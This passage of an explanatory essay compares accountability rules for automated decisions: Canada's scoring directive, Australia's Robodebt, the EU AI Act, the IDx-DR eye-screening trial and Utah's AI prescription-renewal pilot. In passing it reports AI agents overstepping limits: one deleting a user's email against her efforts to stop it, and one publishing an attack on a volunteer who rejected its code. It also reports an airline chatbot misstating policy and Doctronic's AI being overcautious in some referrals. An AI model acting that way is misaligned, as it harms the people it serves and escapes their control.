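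| Duty in the 2024 draft | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | Same as Level I | The notice also directs people to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | A published account of how the system works | Also personal reasons for anyone refused a benefit or service or facing regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
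| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone, but people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, who runs the department | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

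The draft requires more at Level I, the lowest level, than the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which required no notice at that level. A department could therefore use a Level I system without telling the people it affected.

The duty to give personal reasons is the most useful one for someone the department has refused. The department must explain the main factors behind the system's output, with details such as their weights, and how officers used that output. It can state the factors exactly if the system follows a fixed rule, but may only be able to estimate them if the system is a model that learned from past cases. The draft does not specify how accurate the estimate has to be.

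The draft also dropped an earlier duty to release the source code of systems that the government owns. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) explained that departments no longer had to release any other source code. Few applicants would have read the government's code, but researchers and lawyers might have, and they could have found faults that affected thousands of people.

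The requirement for a person to make the final decision begins only at Level III. As with coding agents and bank alerts, it adds little if that person approves by reflex, though the draft does ask officers at Levels III and IV to review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness. The EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, similarly says in a checklist on human oversight that such oversight works only as well as its design and implementation allow. It also says that riskier uses need more formal and fail-safe oversight.

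### From answers to duties

An assessment by Canada's immigration department (IRCC, 2023) shows how the process worked under the 2023 text. The department ticked the category "process optimization and workflow automation", which covers software that finds patterns in large data sets, predicts outcomes and automates specific workflows. Its answers came to 52 points for risk and 35 for safeguards. The safeguards score was too low for the deduction, so the final score stayed at 52, which put the system in Level II.

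The department therefore had to consult at least one qualified expert and publish the review or a summary. It had to post a plain-language notice, study how the system might affect different groups, and give reasons to anyone it refused. It did not need its deputy head's approval, and the directive allowed decisions at that level without direct human involvement.

However, the assessment also says that the system's rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. Google keeps its spam filter secret for much the same reason, since people who know a rule can tailor an application to it. But an applicant has more to lose than the sender of a newsletter. If she can't see the rule, she can't tell whether it was fair, and she has to trust that the expert reviewer judged it properly.

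In a second assessment, from the Government of Canada, the system had 54 points for risk and 37 for safeguards, and a 15% deduction brought its final score to 46. Today a department needs 62 points for safeguards to get the same deduction, so the earlier assessment evidently used a different scale. The Secretariat has repeatedly revised the questions and the scoring, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes, so comparing scores from different years is risky.

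The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a system that helps manage benefit claims 30 points, which put it at Level I, the lowest level. The rules then in force required neither peer review nor notice at that level. According to the assessment, officers recalculate a claim if the client asks about her file. But a client who has never heard of the system may have no reason to ask, so a safeguard of this kind is not much use without notice.

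### Who checks the answers

Departments score their own systems, and a lower level means less work, so they have an incentive to give answers that lower the level. At Level II and above, the peer reviewer is the main outside check. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the reviewer's first job is to confirm the level by checking the answers against the evidence. If they don't match, the reviewer should pause the review until the department has dealt with the discrepancy.

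The reviewer needs at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and the guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. She sees the model "where possible" but does not have to reproduce its results. The review is therefore closer to a document inspection than to the tests an independent assessor would run at Level 3 of the bank profile. The department chooses the reviewer and may pay her. The guide lists payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends paying her institution instead.

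A system scored at Level I needs no outside review, so nobody outside the department has to check that the score is right. A department that underestimates a system's risk enough to score it at Level I therefore avoids the reviewer most likely to notice the mistake. The Secretariat could fix this fairly cheaply by having experts examine a random sample of Level I assessments each year.

There is little evidence on compliance. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, reports that the immigration department had published seven assessments by December 2023, including one for a tool that sorts visa applications from overseas, rated Level II. The number of published assessments can't show compliance without the number of systems that needed one. The department also lists its tools publicly in the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*. One entry describes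 a system that automatically approves the eligibility of routine visitor-visa applications and leaves an officer to assess admissibility and make the final decision. This is more than many private users of AI disclose.

In its 2024 review, the Secretariat sought to "increase and verify" compliance with the directive. It proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system meets the directive before the system launches, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. The assessment tool's current instructions refer to a second reporting requirement that was not in the 2023 directive, which suggests that the government adopted at least part of the proposal. Requiring approval makes an official answerable for the summary, but the summary is still the department's own account of its system.

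### Robodebt: a simple rule that was unlawful

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test of these rules because its fault did not come from complicated software. In the second half of the 2010s, the Australian government compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income in tax records, and demanded money back where the two seemed to disagree. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave only a yearly total, so the scheme divided that total evenly across the year. Social security law did not allow the government to establish a debt this way. The scheme ended in refunds and a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry.

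An example with invented figures shows how averaging can produce a false debt. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, $26,000 in all. She then loses her job and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, giving her an income of $1,000 in each. On that basis she was overpaid by $450 a fortnight, so the rule produces a debt of $5,850 over 13 fortnights, although she owes nothing.

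The rule gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so officials who tested it on people with steady jobs would have found no errors, however many they tested. But people who receive benefits for part of a year often do so because their income has changed, and the rule gives the wrong answer for them.

This rule was simple enough for anyone who could do long division to inspect, so making the software more transparent would not have revealed much. The scheme did what the government wanted in the narrow sense that it produced debts from mismatched records. That left unanswered whether it avoided demanding money people didn't owe. In engineering terms, the software could pass verification because it divided correctly, but it failed validation because the specification was unlawful.

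Canada's directive did not apply to an Australian scheme, so we can only infer what it would have required. The first difficulty is whether it would have covered the scheme. Canada's guide exempts systems that only automate calculations or follow rules set out in legislation without replacing judgment. An official who believed that averaging was just arithmetic, or that the law already provided for it, could have concluded in good faith that the scheme was exempt, relying on the same legal mistake as the scheme itself.

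The directive would probably have covered it, because treating unknown fortnightly earnings as equal is a judgment about missing evidence. The guide also expressly includes systems that assess a client or match data from several sources for an officer.

If so, the most relevant safeguard would have been the requirement, at every level, that departments consult their lawyers from the concept stage. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether the project needs new legal authority. Either could have exposed the problem before anyone received a letter. But departments don't need their lawyers' agreement, and officials who want a project to go ahead may discount unwelcome advice.

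The other duties look less certain to help. The peer-review guide calls for technical and ethical experts and does not mention lawyers, though it does instruct departments to document their legal authority. A person making the final decision might have checked only that the arithmetic was right. Reasons specific to each person would have helped more if they had said plainly that the government had assumed equal earnings in every fortnight, because the woman in the example would have seen the error at once. She would still have needed payslips to prove it and a quick way to appeal, so the Canadian draft's requirement for "timely, effective, and easy to access" recourse matters.

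### The EU's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems according to how people use them. It bans some uses, such as inferring employees' or pupils' emotions in workplaces and schools. It classes others as high-risk, including uses in recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. The high-risk list also covers AI that public authorities use to examine visa applications or to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The Act sets transparency requirements for a further group of systems, which includes chatbots. It places few or no requirements on most other systems, such as spam filters.

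The groups overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants must tell them it is AI, and it may also be high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) note that complying with the transparency duty does not make a banned use lawful.

Articles 9 to 15 of the Act set out what a high-risk system has to satisfy before a provider, the organisation that develops it or has it developed, can put it on the market:

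| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
| 10 Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias |
| 11 Documentation | Record how the system works and how it meets the requirements |
| 12 Record-keeping | Make the system log events automatically |
| 13 Information for deployers | Supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits |
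| 14 Human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an appropriate level of each |

Most of this information goes to regulators and to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a welfare office). The person being assessed sees little of it. Deployers of high-risk systems must also tell people when such a system makes or assists a decision about them.

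Visa applications show the difference between Canada's score and the EU's list. Canada's tool for sorting overseas applications was in Level II, so the directive did not require a person to make the final decision. In the EU, AI that helps officials examine visa applications is on the high-risk list, so its provider would have to design it for human oversight. Good data or strong privacy measures would not exempt the provider from this requirement, though they can help a Canadian department get the 15% deduction from its score.

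A list is easier to apply, and it gives a department fewer ways to justify choosing a lower tier. But the stricter duties apply only to listed uses, and a small employer's tool for sorting fifty job applications faces much the same duties as one that screens millions. Canada has considered combining the two approaches. In its 2024 review, the Secretariat proposed a list of unacceptable uses that closely resembles the EU's bans, including social scoring and predicting crime from someone's profile alone.

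Robodebt might have fallen outside the EU AI Act altogether. The Act applies only to AI systems, and the Commission's guidelines exclude simple automated responses based on fixed rules from that definition. Robodebt's formula, which divided a yearly income by 26, was simpler still. On this interpretation, Articles 9 to 15 would not have applied to an unlawful formula that affected a whole country's benefit claimants, but all of them would have applied to a fairly accurate machine-learning model doing the same job. Canada's directive is better on this point because it covers rules-based systems whenever they replace or assist judgment.

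The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, amended the act in June 2026 to postpone them, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products. Until then, people in the EU depend on other laws, such as data protection and discrimination law, when a high-risk system makes a mistake about them.

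### Telling people they are dealing with AI

The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since August 2, 2026. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people to tell them, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The notice isn't required when this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some law-enforcement systems are also exempt. The duty still applies if an employee could step in, but no notice is needed if the employee has properly reviewed the AI's answer and sends it herself.

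Article 50 also sets separate labelling or notice rules for synthetic images, deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions. The first duty matters most for someone relying on an agent. The Commission says this duty is meant to let people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and "calibrate their trust".

A customer who sees a notice that she is talking to a machine may become more careful, which is useful if she would have believed a person without question. But the notice is the same whether the chatbot is right 99% of the time or 60%, so it doesn't help her match her trust to the chatbot's reliability. To do that, she needs to know how often it is wrong about the kind of question she is asking.

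Air Canada's chatbot shows the limits of a notice. It told a customer that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, although the airline's policy, published elsewhere on the same website, did not allow this. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's error and ordered it to pay compensation.

A sentence at the top of the chat saying "you are talking to an AI" would not have corrected the answer or given the customer a reason to doubt it more than any other. Recourse protected him, and it worked because his loss was financial and he had a record of the conversation. Someone who misses the deadline for an asylum claim because a chatbot gave the wrong date may also have a record but no adequate remedy. A public body could prevent many such errors by having its chatbot quote and link to the official rule whenever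 a deadline or an entitlement is at stake.

### AI agents under the Act

AI agents raise a further problem because they take actions as well as answer questions. Gardhouse and Oueslati accept that the AI Act applies to agents in principle but argue that it fits them badly in practice. They identify gaps in five areas: performance, misuse, privacy, equity and oversight.

Gardhouse and Oueslati's argument about performance concerns accuracy, which Article 15 requires. Accuracy can be measured only by comparing the system's output with a correct answer. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and people can reasonably disagree about the best result, so they are right that one accuracy figure would mean little here. But some of the agent's errors would still be plain, such as refusing a family that meets every legal condition or contacting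 an employer without permission. Regulators could require separate limits for errors like these, as the bank profile does with its floors, without first agreeing on the ideal allocation.

Their point about oversight is stronger. Article 14 requires people to be able to stop a high-risk system, which assumes that stopping it leaves things in an acceptable state. An agent that has sent half of a batch of payments has no obvious safe state to return to, and it may have sent them before anyone could react. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting her email while she ran to her computer. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the law to give more weight to technical controls, such as automatic logging and detecting unusual behaviour, and less to human vigilance.

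The privacy objection is that the Act expects a provider to check a finite set of data before launch, but an agent keeps collecting information as it works and carries it from one task to another. An assistant that reads a user's medical email could later draw on it while writing to her employer, and no check of the original data would reveal that risk.

On misuse, Gardhouse and Oueslati object that the Act's examples of attacks predate AI agents and omit prompt injection. This gap may matter less than the others if regulators read the law broadly, because providers of high-risk systems must guard against attacks in general. On equity, they note that the Act does not require an assessment of effects on fundamental rights for many high-risk uses, including private employers' hiring systems.

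The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2026, two months after their article, provide a partial answer. They confirm that agents fall under Article 50 if they can interact with people while booking, negotiating, buying or handling correspondence. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. It must also identify itself to the person who gave it the task at key steps, such as authorisation and reporting. If the provider can't know in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must build the agent to disclose itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

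Naming the person behind an agent helps anyone the agent harms to seek recourse. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent running on OpenClaw that wrote and published an attack on a volunteer after he rejected its software contribution in February 2026. A label saying "AI" would have helped him little, but the name of whoever was running the agent would have told him whom to hold responsible.

But the guidelines are not binding, and they interpret only Article 50. They do not explain how to measure an agent's accuracy, or what stopping it should mean once it has acted. An agent could follow them fully and still make the kind of error that Operator made with the eggs. It could identify itself to the shop and to Fowler at the point of authorisation, then buy the eggs without waiting for an answer.

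The guidelines also acknowledge that providers cannot always predict where an agent will interact with people, which partly supports the critics. Applying the Act's high-risk list depends on knowing what a system is for. A general-purpose agent might book a flight and then rank job applicants, and only the second use is on the list.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards for high-risk systems to specify how the rules on oversight, data and accuracy apply to agents. When they wrote, the standards were due in late 2026. The postponement to December 2027 leaves time to include this guidance.

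### Measuring wrong decisions

Neither Canada's directive nor the AI Act sets a maximum rate of wrong decisions. In Canada's questionnaire, departments state how they expect a system to perform against targets they choose themselves. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Some flexibility is unavoidable, since wrongly refusing someone a fishing permit does much less harm than wrongly refusing them asylum. Applicants can still reasonably ask how often a system is wrong about people like them, which governments can find out.

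Appeals are a poor guide to how many refusals were wrong. Suppose a department refuses 100,000 applications a year, 2,000 people appeal and 1,000 of them win. The department knows that at least 1,000 refusals, or 1%, were mistaken. This is only a minimum, because many people with good cases give up or never learn that they can appeal. The 50% success rate can't be applied to all refusals either, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

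The department would learn more by having experienced officers re-decide 300 randomly chosen refusals without seeing the system's output. If they agree with every refusal, the 3/n rule puts the error rate below about 1%, or 1,000 people a year. The department can then decide whether that is tolerable and publish the figure. It should also sample separately from groups for whom the system might fail, such as people whose income changed during the year. A few dozen such checks would probably have exposed the flaw in Robodebt's averaging rule, provided that the officers worked from the law and people's actual payslips rather than the rule itself.

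## AI that diagnoses and prescribes

Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act set no limit on how often a system may be wrong. For some medical AI, developers and regulators discuss a figure before patients depend on it. IDx-DR, which checks people with diabetes for eye disease, went through a trial with targets fixed in advance. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images, the first such authorisation for an AI in any field of medicine. By contrast, doctors are checking the decisions of Doctronic's AI, which renews prescriptions in Utah, on real patients during a pilot. The state agreed not to enforce certain laws against the company.

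### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among Americans of working age. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend.

IDx-DR lets a family doctor's staff do the check during an ordinary visit. A staff member takes four photographs of the retinas, and one algorithm reports within seconds whether they are good enough to use. A second algorithm looks for the signs a specialist would, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and combines them to report whether it has detected more than mild disease. If it has, the patient should see a specialist.

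*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of an AI system that detects diabetic retinopathy. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary-care sites, where the sites' own staff ran the system after four hours of training. The developers locked the software before the trial began, so nobody could adjust it as results came in.

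To find out who had the disease, certified photographers took a second set of images, in stereo, that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first. They also took a scan that shows swelling at the retina's centre. A reading centre in Wisconsin, which grades eye images for major drug trials, then judged how severe the disease was. IDx-DR's results were therefore checked against judgements based on better evidence than IDx-DR had.

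| Measure | What it means | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the system detects | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the system clears | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Of 198 people with more than mild disease, the system detected 173 and missed 25. Its sensitivity met the 85% target, but the confidence interval extends below that, so the true figure could be a few points short. Most of the misses were milder cases. The system missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and it detected all 16 with the most advanced form.

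The reading centre could not complete its grading for 40 people. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the system had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%. Few developers volunteer a figure like that, which helps a buyer judge how much the missing data could matter. Another 33 people got no result because their photographs were too poor, and 10 of them had the disease. A clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would miss those 10 people.

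An almost identical version of the system had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory data set. A buyer relying on that figure would expect it to miss 3 cases in 100, but in a doctor's office it misses about 13. Abràmoff and colleagues expected the drop. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same images as the AI, so neither could see disease outside the frame. The clinic staff also took worse pictures than experienced photographers.

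Ophthalmologists miss cases too. In three earlier studies that used the same grading scale, their average sensitivity when they examined the eye directly was 33%, 34% and 73%. Those studies involved different patients, so the figures don't allow a fair comparison between the doctors and the AI. But they do show why agreement with doctors would have been a poor test, since an AI that perfectly copied the ophthalmologists in the first study would have missed about two-thirds of the cases.

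The paper lists IDx, the maker, among its authors' affiliations, so the outside reading centre matters more. IDx could not influence the grades by choosing friendly reviewers.

### What the FDA authorised

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, based partly on these results. The authorisation sets what the bank profile calls an operating boundary. It covers only the detection of more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

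Patients may not realise how few conditions the system looks for. In the trial, it was not looking for glaucoma or macular degeneration, which can both cause sight loss. It did not flag 6 people with a feature that can indicate glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of them had the disease. It also did not flag 13 people with changes that can belong to macular degeneration. A patient who hears that the AI found nothing may skip the eye examination that would have found these conditions, so the clinic has to tell her what the system did not check for.

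Mistakes inside the boundary are partly reversible. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist, who will examine the eye before treating anything. A missed case can be caught at the next annual check, but many patients don't come back for it. Of the 581 people the system cleared in the trial, 25 had the disease, or about 1 in 23. The share should be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers enrolled extra people at higher risk.

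Digital Diagnostics now sells the system as LumineticsCore. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a Dutch study put its sensitivity at 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard, so "87% sensitive" means little unless the reader knows who decided which patients were ill. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use the system and, exceptionally, accepts contractual liability for the results. Later developers have produced the same kind of evidence. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) describe three trials of a rival system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in all. Experts at a reading centre again marked the results.

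### How Doctronic renews a prescription

A Utah programme suspends particular rules so that companies can try out AI products. The terms for Doctronic are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The state's licensing division promises not to take action against the company for letting software do a job the law reserves for licensed professionals. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time.

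A patient proves her identity online and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system compares the details with Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects she has noticed, what else she takes and what has changed in her health. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor. It isn't allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI and can also ask for a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

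The list attached to the agreement has 192 entries. Many are among the safest prescription drugs, such as vitamin D, fluoride and hay-fever tablets. Others are antidepressants, contraceptives and diabetes drugs. The list also includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm. It excludes controlled substances and injections.

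Doctors' checks shrink in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends the renewal and a doctor reviews it afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review a sample of 5% to 10% each month.

Published accounts of these numbers differ. Becker's Hospital Review reported a threshold of 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires a review of every case. A patient could get three different answers about whether a doctor will review her renewal.

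The agreement also lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI has to reach. In a letter of April 2026, the state said the company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to phase two. That condition is stricter than a count of patients, but officials must judge whether the company has met it because they have no pass mark like the one set for IDx-DR before its first patient was tested.

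### What 250 patients can show

If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the 3/n rule would put the AI's error rate below about 1.2%. Whether that is low enough depends on the drug.

If an AI handles 10,000 renewals a year with an error rate of 1.2%, it gets 120 wrong. If the drug is a hay-fever tablet, 120 people take something they no longer need for another one to three months. If it is a blood thinner, and 1 in 20 wrong renewals (an invented figure) leads to a serious bleed, six people a year have one. If the state would accept one serious bleed a year, the tolerable error rate is 1 ÷ (10,000 × 1/20), or 1 in 500. It would take about 1,500 blood-thinner renewals without an error to show that the AI meets that rate.

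The first 250 patients are too few to establish error rates for individual drugs or classes of drugs. The list has 192 drugs, so that is little more than one patient per drug. If a dozen of them took blood thinners and all went well, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. If the threshold is 250 patients in each class, as Becker's Hospital Review reported, the evidence would be much better, because blood thinners have their own class among the nine on the list. Even if all 250 patients in a class went well, though, the true error rate for that class could still be as high as 1.2%.

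Phase two would add 1,000 patients, and finding no errors in either phase would lower the upper bound on the overall error rate to about 0.24%. But in that phase the doctor reviews a renewal only after the patient has the pills. In phase three a doctor reviews at most one renewal in ten, so at least nine in ten wrong renewals go unreviewed unless a patient or pharmacist complains.

A fair target also has to account for what happens without the AI. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because people do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. If the AI keeps people on drugs they need, it could make some mistakes and still do more good than harm, but nobody has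 shown that it does. After about three months, the state wrote in the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

### What doctors' agreement measures

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Either the first or the second doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

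That second figure is inflated because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected. The second review could therefore turn an objection into an approval, but not the reverse. Any mistakes among the 91% that the first doctor had approved went uncorrected. A fairer method would also send a random sample of approvals to the second doctor.

Even by the generous figure, neither doctor found 3% of the recommended renewals appropriate on the information available. Those renewals would not necessarily have hurt anyone. At about three months, Doctronic had rated the disagreements as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk", and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. But both the ratings and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own. The state has since begun an independent review.

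The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctors thought this was right in 69% of those cases and overcautious in 31%. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other founder, said that Doctronic could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the results so far will come from an earlier version. The agreement allows this kind of continuous improvement, whereas IDx-DR's developers could not change the software while others tested it.

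More seriously, the doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new medicine, the doctor would not know about it either, and the two would agree. In the IDx-DR trial, by contrast, the graders had photographs and scans that the AI never saw. In an equivalent test in Utah, a doctor who did not know the AI's findings would examine a sample of patients in person, review their full records and new blood tests, and decide whether each drug should continue.

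Doctronic's earlier evidence has the same flaw. The company told Utah that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The AI's leading diagnosis matched in only 81%, so the standard for matching treatment plans must have been loose. The company's two founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether a long-term drug is still right. Oskowitz told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but none of these figures comes close to supporting that claim.

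### The doctors' objections and the missing record

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot at once. It wrote in April that every renewal requires clinical judgement, because a doctor has to check the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and decide whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without such a check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Under the agreement, the company's results go to the state medical board.

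The state refused a day later. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials answered that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but it doesn't address the board's point about phases two and three, when doctors will no longer approve every renewal.

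Others share the worry. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, said that AI without a doctor's input poses "serious risks". Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected to treating prescription renewal as an administrative chore. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician works out whether the drug is causing it.

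The state replies that human renewals are often less careful than this. Its memorandum describes covering doctors who work through queues of requests with little review of recent tests. In Utah a pharmacist may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber. The comparison is reasonable but limited, as the state admits. A pharmacist usually sees the patient in person and may remember her. The AI also handles long-term illness, where the patient's history matters most.

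Surescripts records which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether a patient has weakened kidneys, is pregnant, or was recently told by a hospital to stop taking a drug. Her medical record might include this information. Utah considered requiring the AI to check that record but decided against it, because about 22% of adults in the state have no regular primary-care provider and a strict rule could exclude the people the pilot is for. The state instead proposed that Doctronic urge patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline both.

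Part of its reasoning was that the list already left out drugs that need routine laboratory tests. The same memorandum undercuts this. It gives metformin and statins as examples of drugs for which recent test results matter, and the list contains both. It also recommends new conditions for drugs that the state had already allowed:

| Drug | What the state proposed in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Flecainide | Remove it from the list |
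| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (against blood clots) | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned operations before every renewal, and pass any "yes" to a doctor; require current laboratory results and regular visits |
| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew a short course automatically; require a doctor's visit at day 60 for long-term use, then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone (for blood pressure) | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a visit at day 90 |

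These rules are sensible, and the critics deserve much of the credit, because the state was responding to concerns that members of its medical and pharmacy boards had raised in public. The rules came four months after the launch. By November the state had dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, so doctors had been checking the riskier renewals throughout.

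The FDA told Politico at the launch that AI prescription renewal was outside its purview. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the agency had signalled no plan to intervene. An AI that renews blood thinners therefore needed an agreement with a state office rather than a trial like the 900-patient one required for an AI that examines photographs of the retina.

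### Who pays when the AI is wrong

Utah's waiver covers enforcement by the licensing division. The agreement states more than once that an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic also bought malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

The company's terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200. A court might not have enforced these terms, but a patient who read them after a stroke could easily have concluded that she had no claim. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

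Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after launch with less scrutiny than the original version received. Pavelle has said he hopes to add more drugs, including some injections, once the system has proved safe. Under the bank profile, the old evidence would not count in a new domain, so the company would have to test again.

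### The pilots that followed

Utah approved three more health pilots in October 2026, and their terms suggest it learned from the first. August AI will renew prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs ranked by risk, starting with the safer ones. Its agreement has clearer terms on liability, better links to patients' records and an outside evaluator, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. August AI needs the regulators' written approval before it can reduce human oversight. Its system also screens patients for suicidal thoughts, according to a law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

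Nolla Health's AI goes further than Doctronic's because it writes initial prescriptions, though only for acne and only for eight creams and gels. A doctor reviews the prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, those for the next 400 patients weekly, and then at least 10% each month. The company met the licensing board before it launched, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

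If Nolla's AI made no errors with 100 patients, its true error rate could still be as high as 3%. That is weaker evidence than Doctronic's 250, but it is probably enough for a cream that the patient can stop using and whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla's AI is more ambitious than Doctronic's but needs less evidence because the harm it could do is smaller and easier to undo.

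### Can a doctor catch the AI's mistakes by reading its reasons?

Doctronic must log every decision point, so a reviewing doctor can follow the reasoning behind a prescription renewal. This should help the doctor catch errors that show up in the log, such as the AI calling two listed drugs safe to combine when they interact. But the log won't show a drug that the patient forgot to mention, however clearly the AI explains its reasoning.

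Reasons can also persuade a doctor to accept a recommendation she ought to reject. Suppose a doctor reviews 1,000 recommended renewals, of which 30 are wrong, first without the AI's reasons and then with them. The figures are invented:

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right renewals she approves, out of 970 | 900 | 950 |
| Wrong renewals she approves, out of 30 | 10 | 20 |
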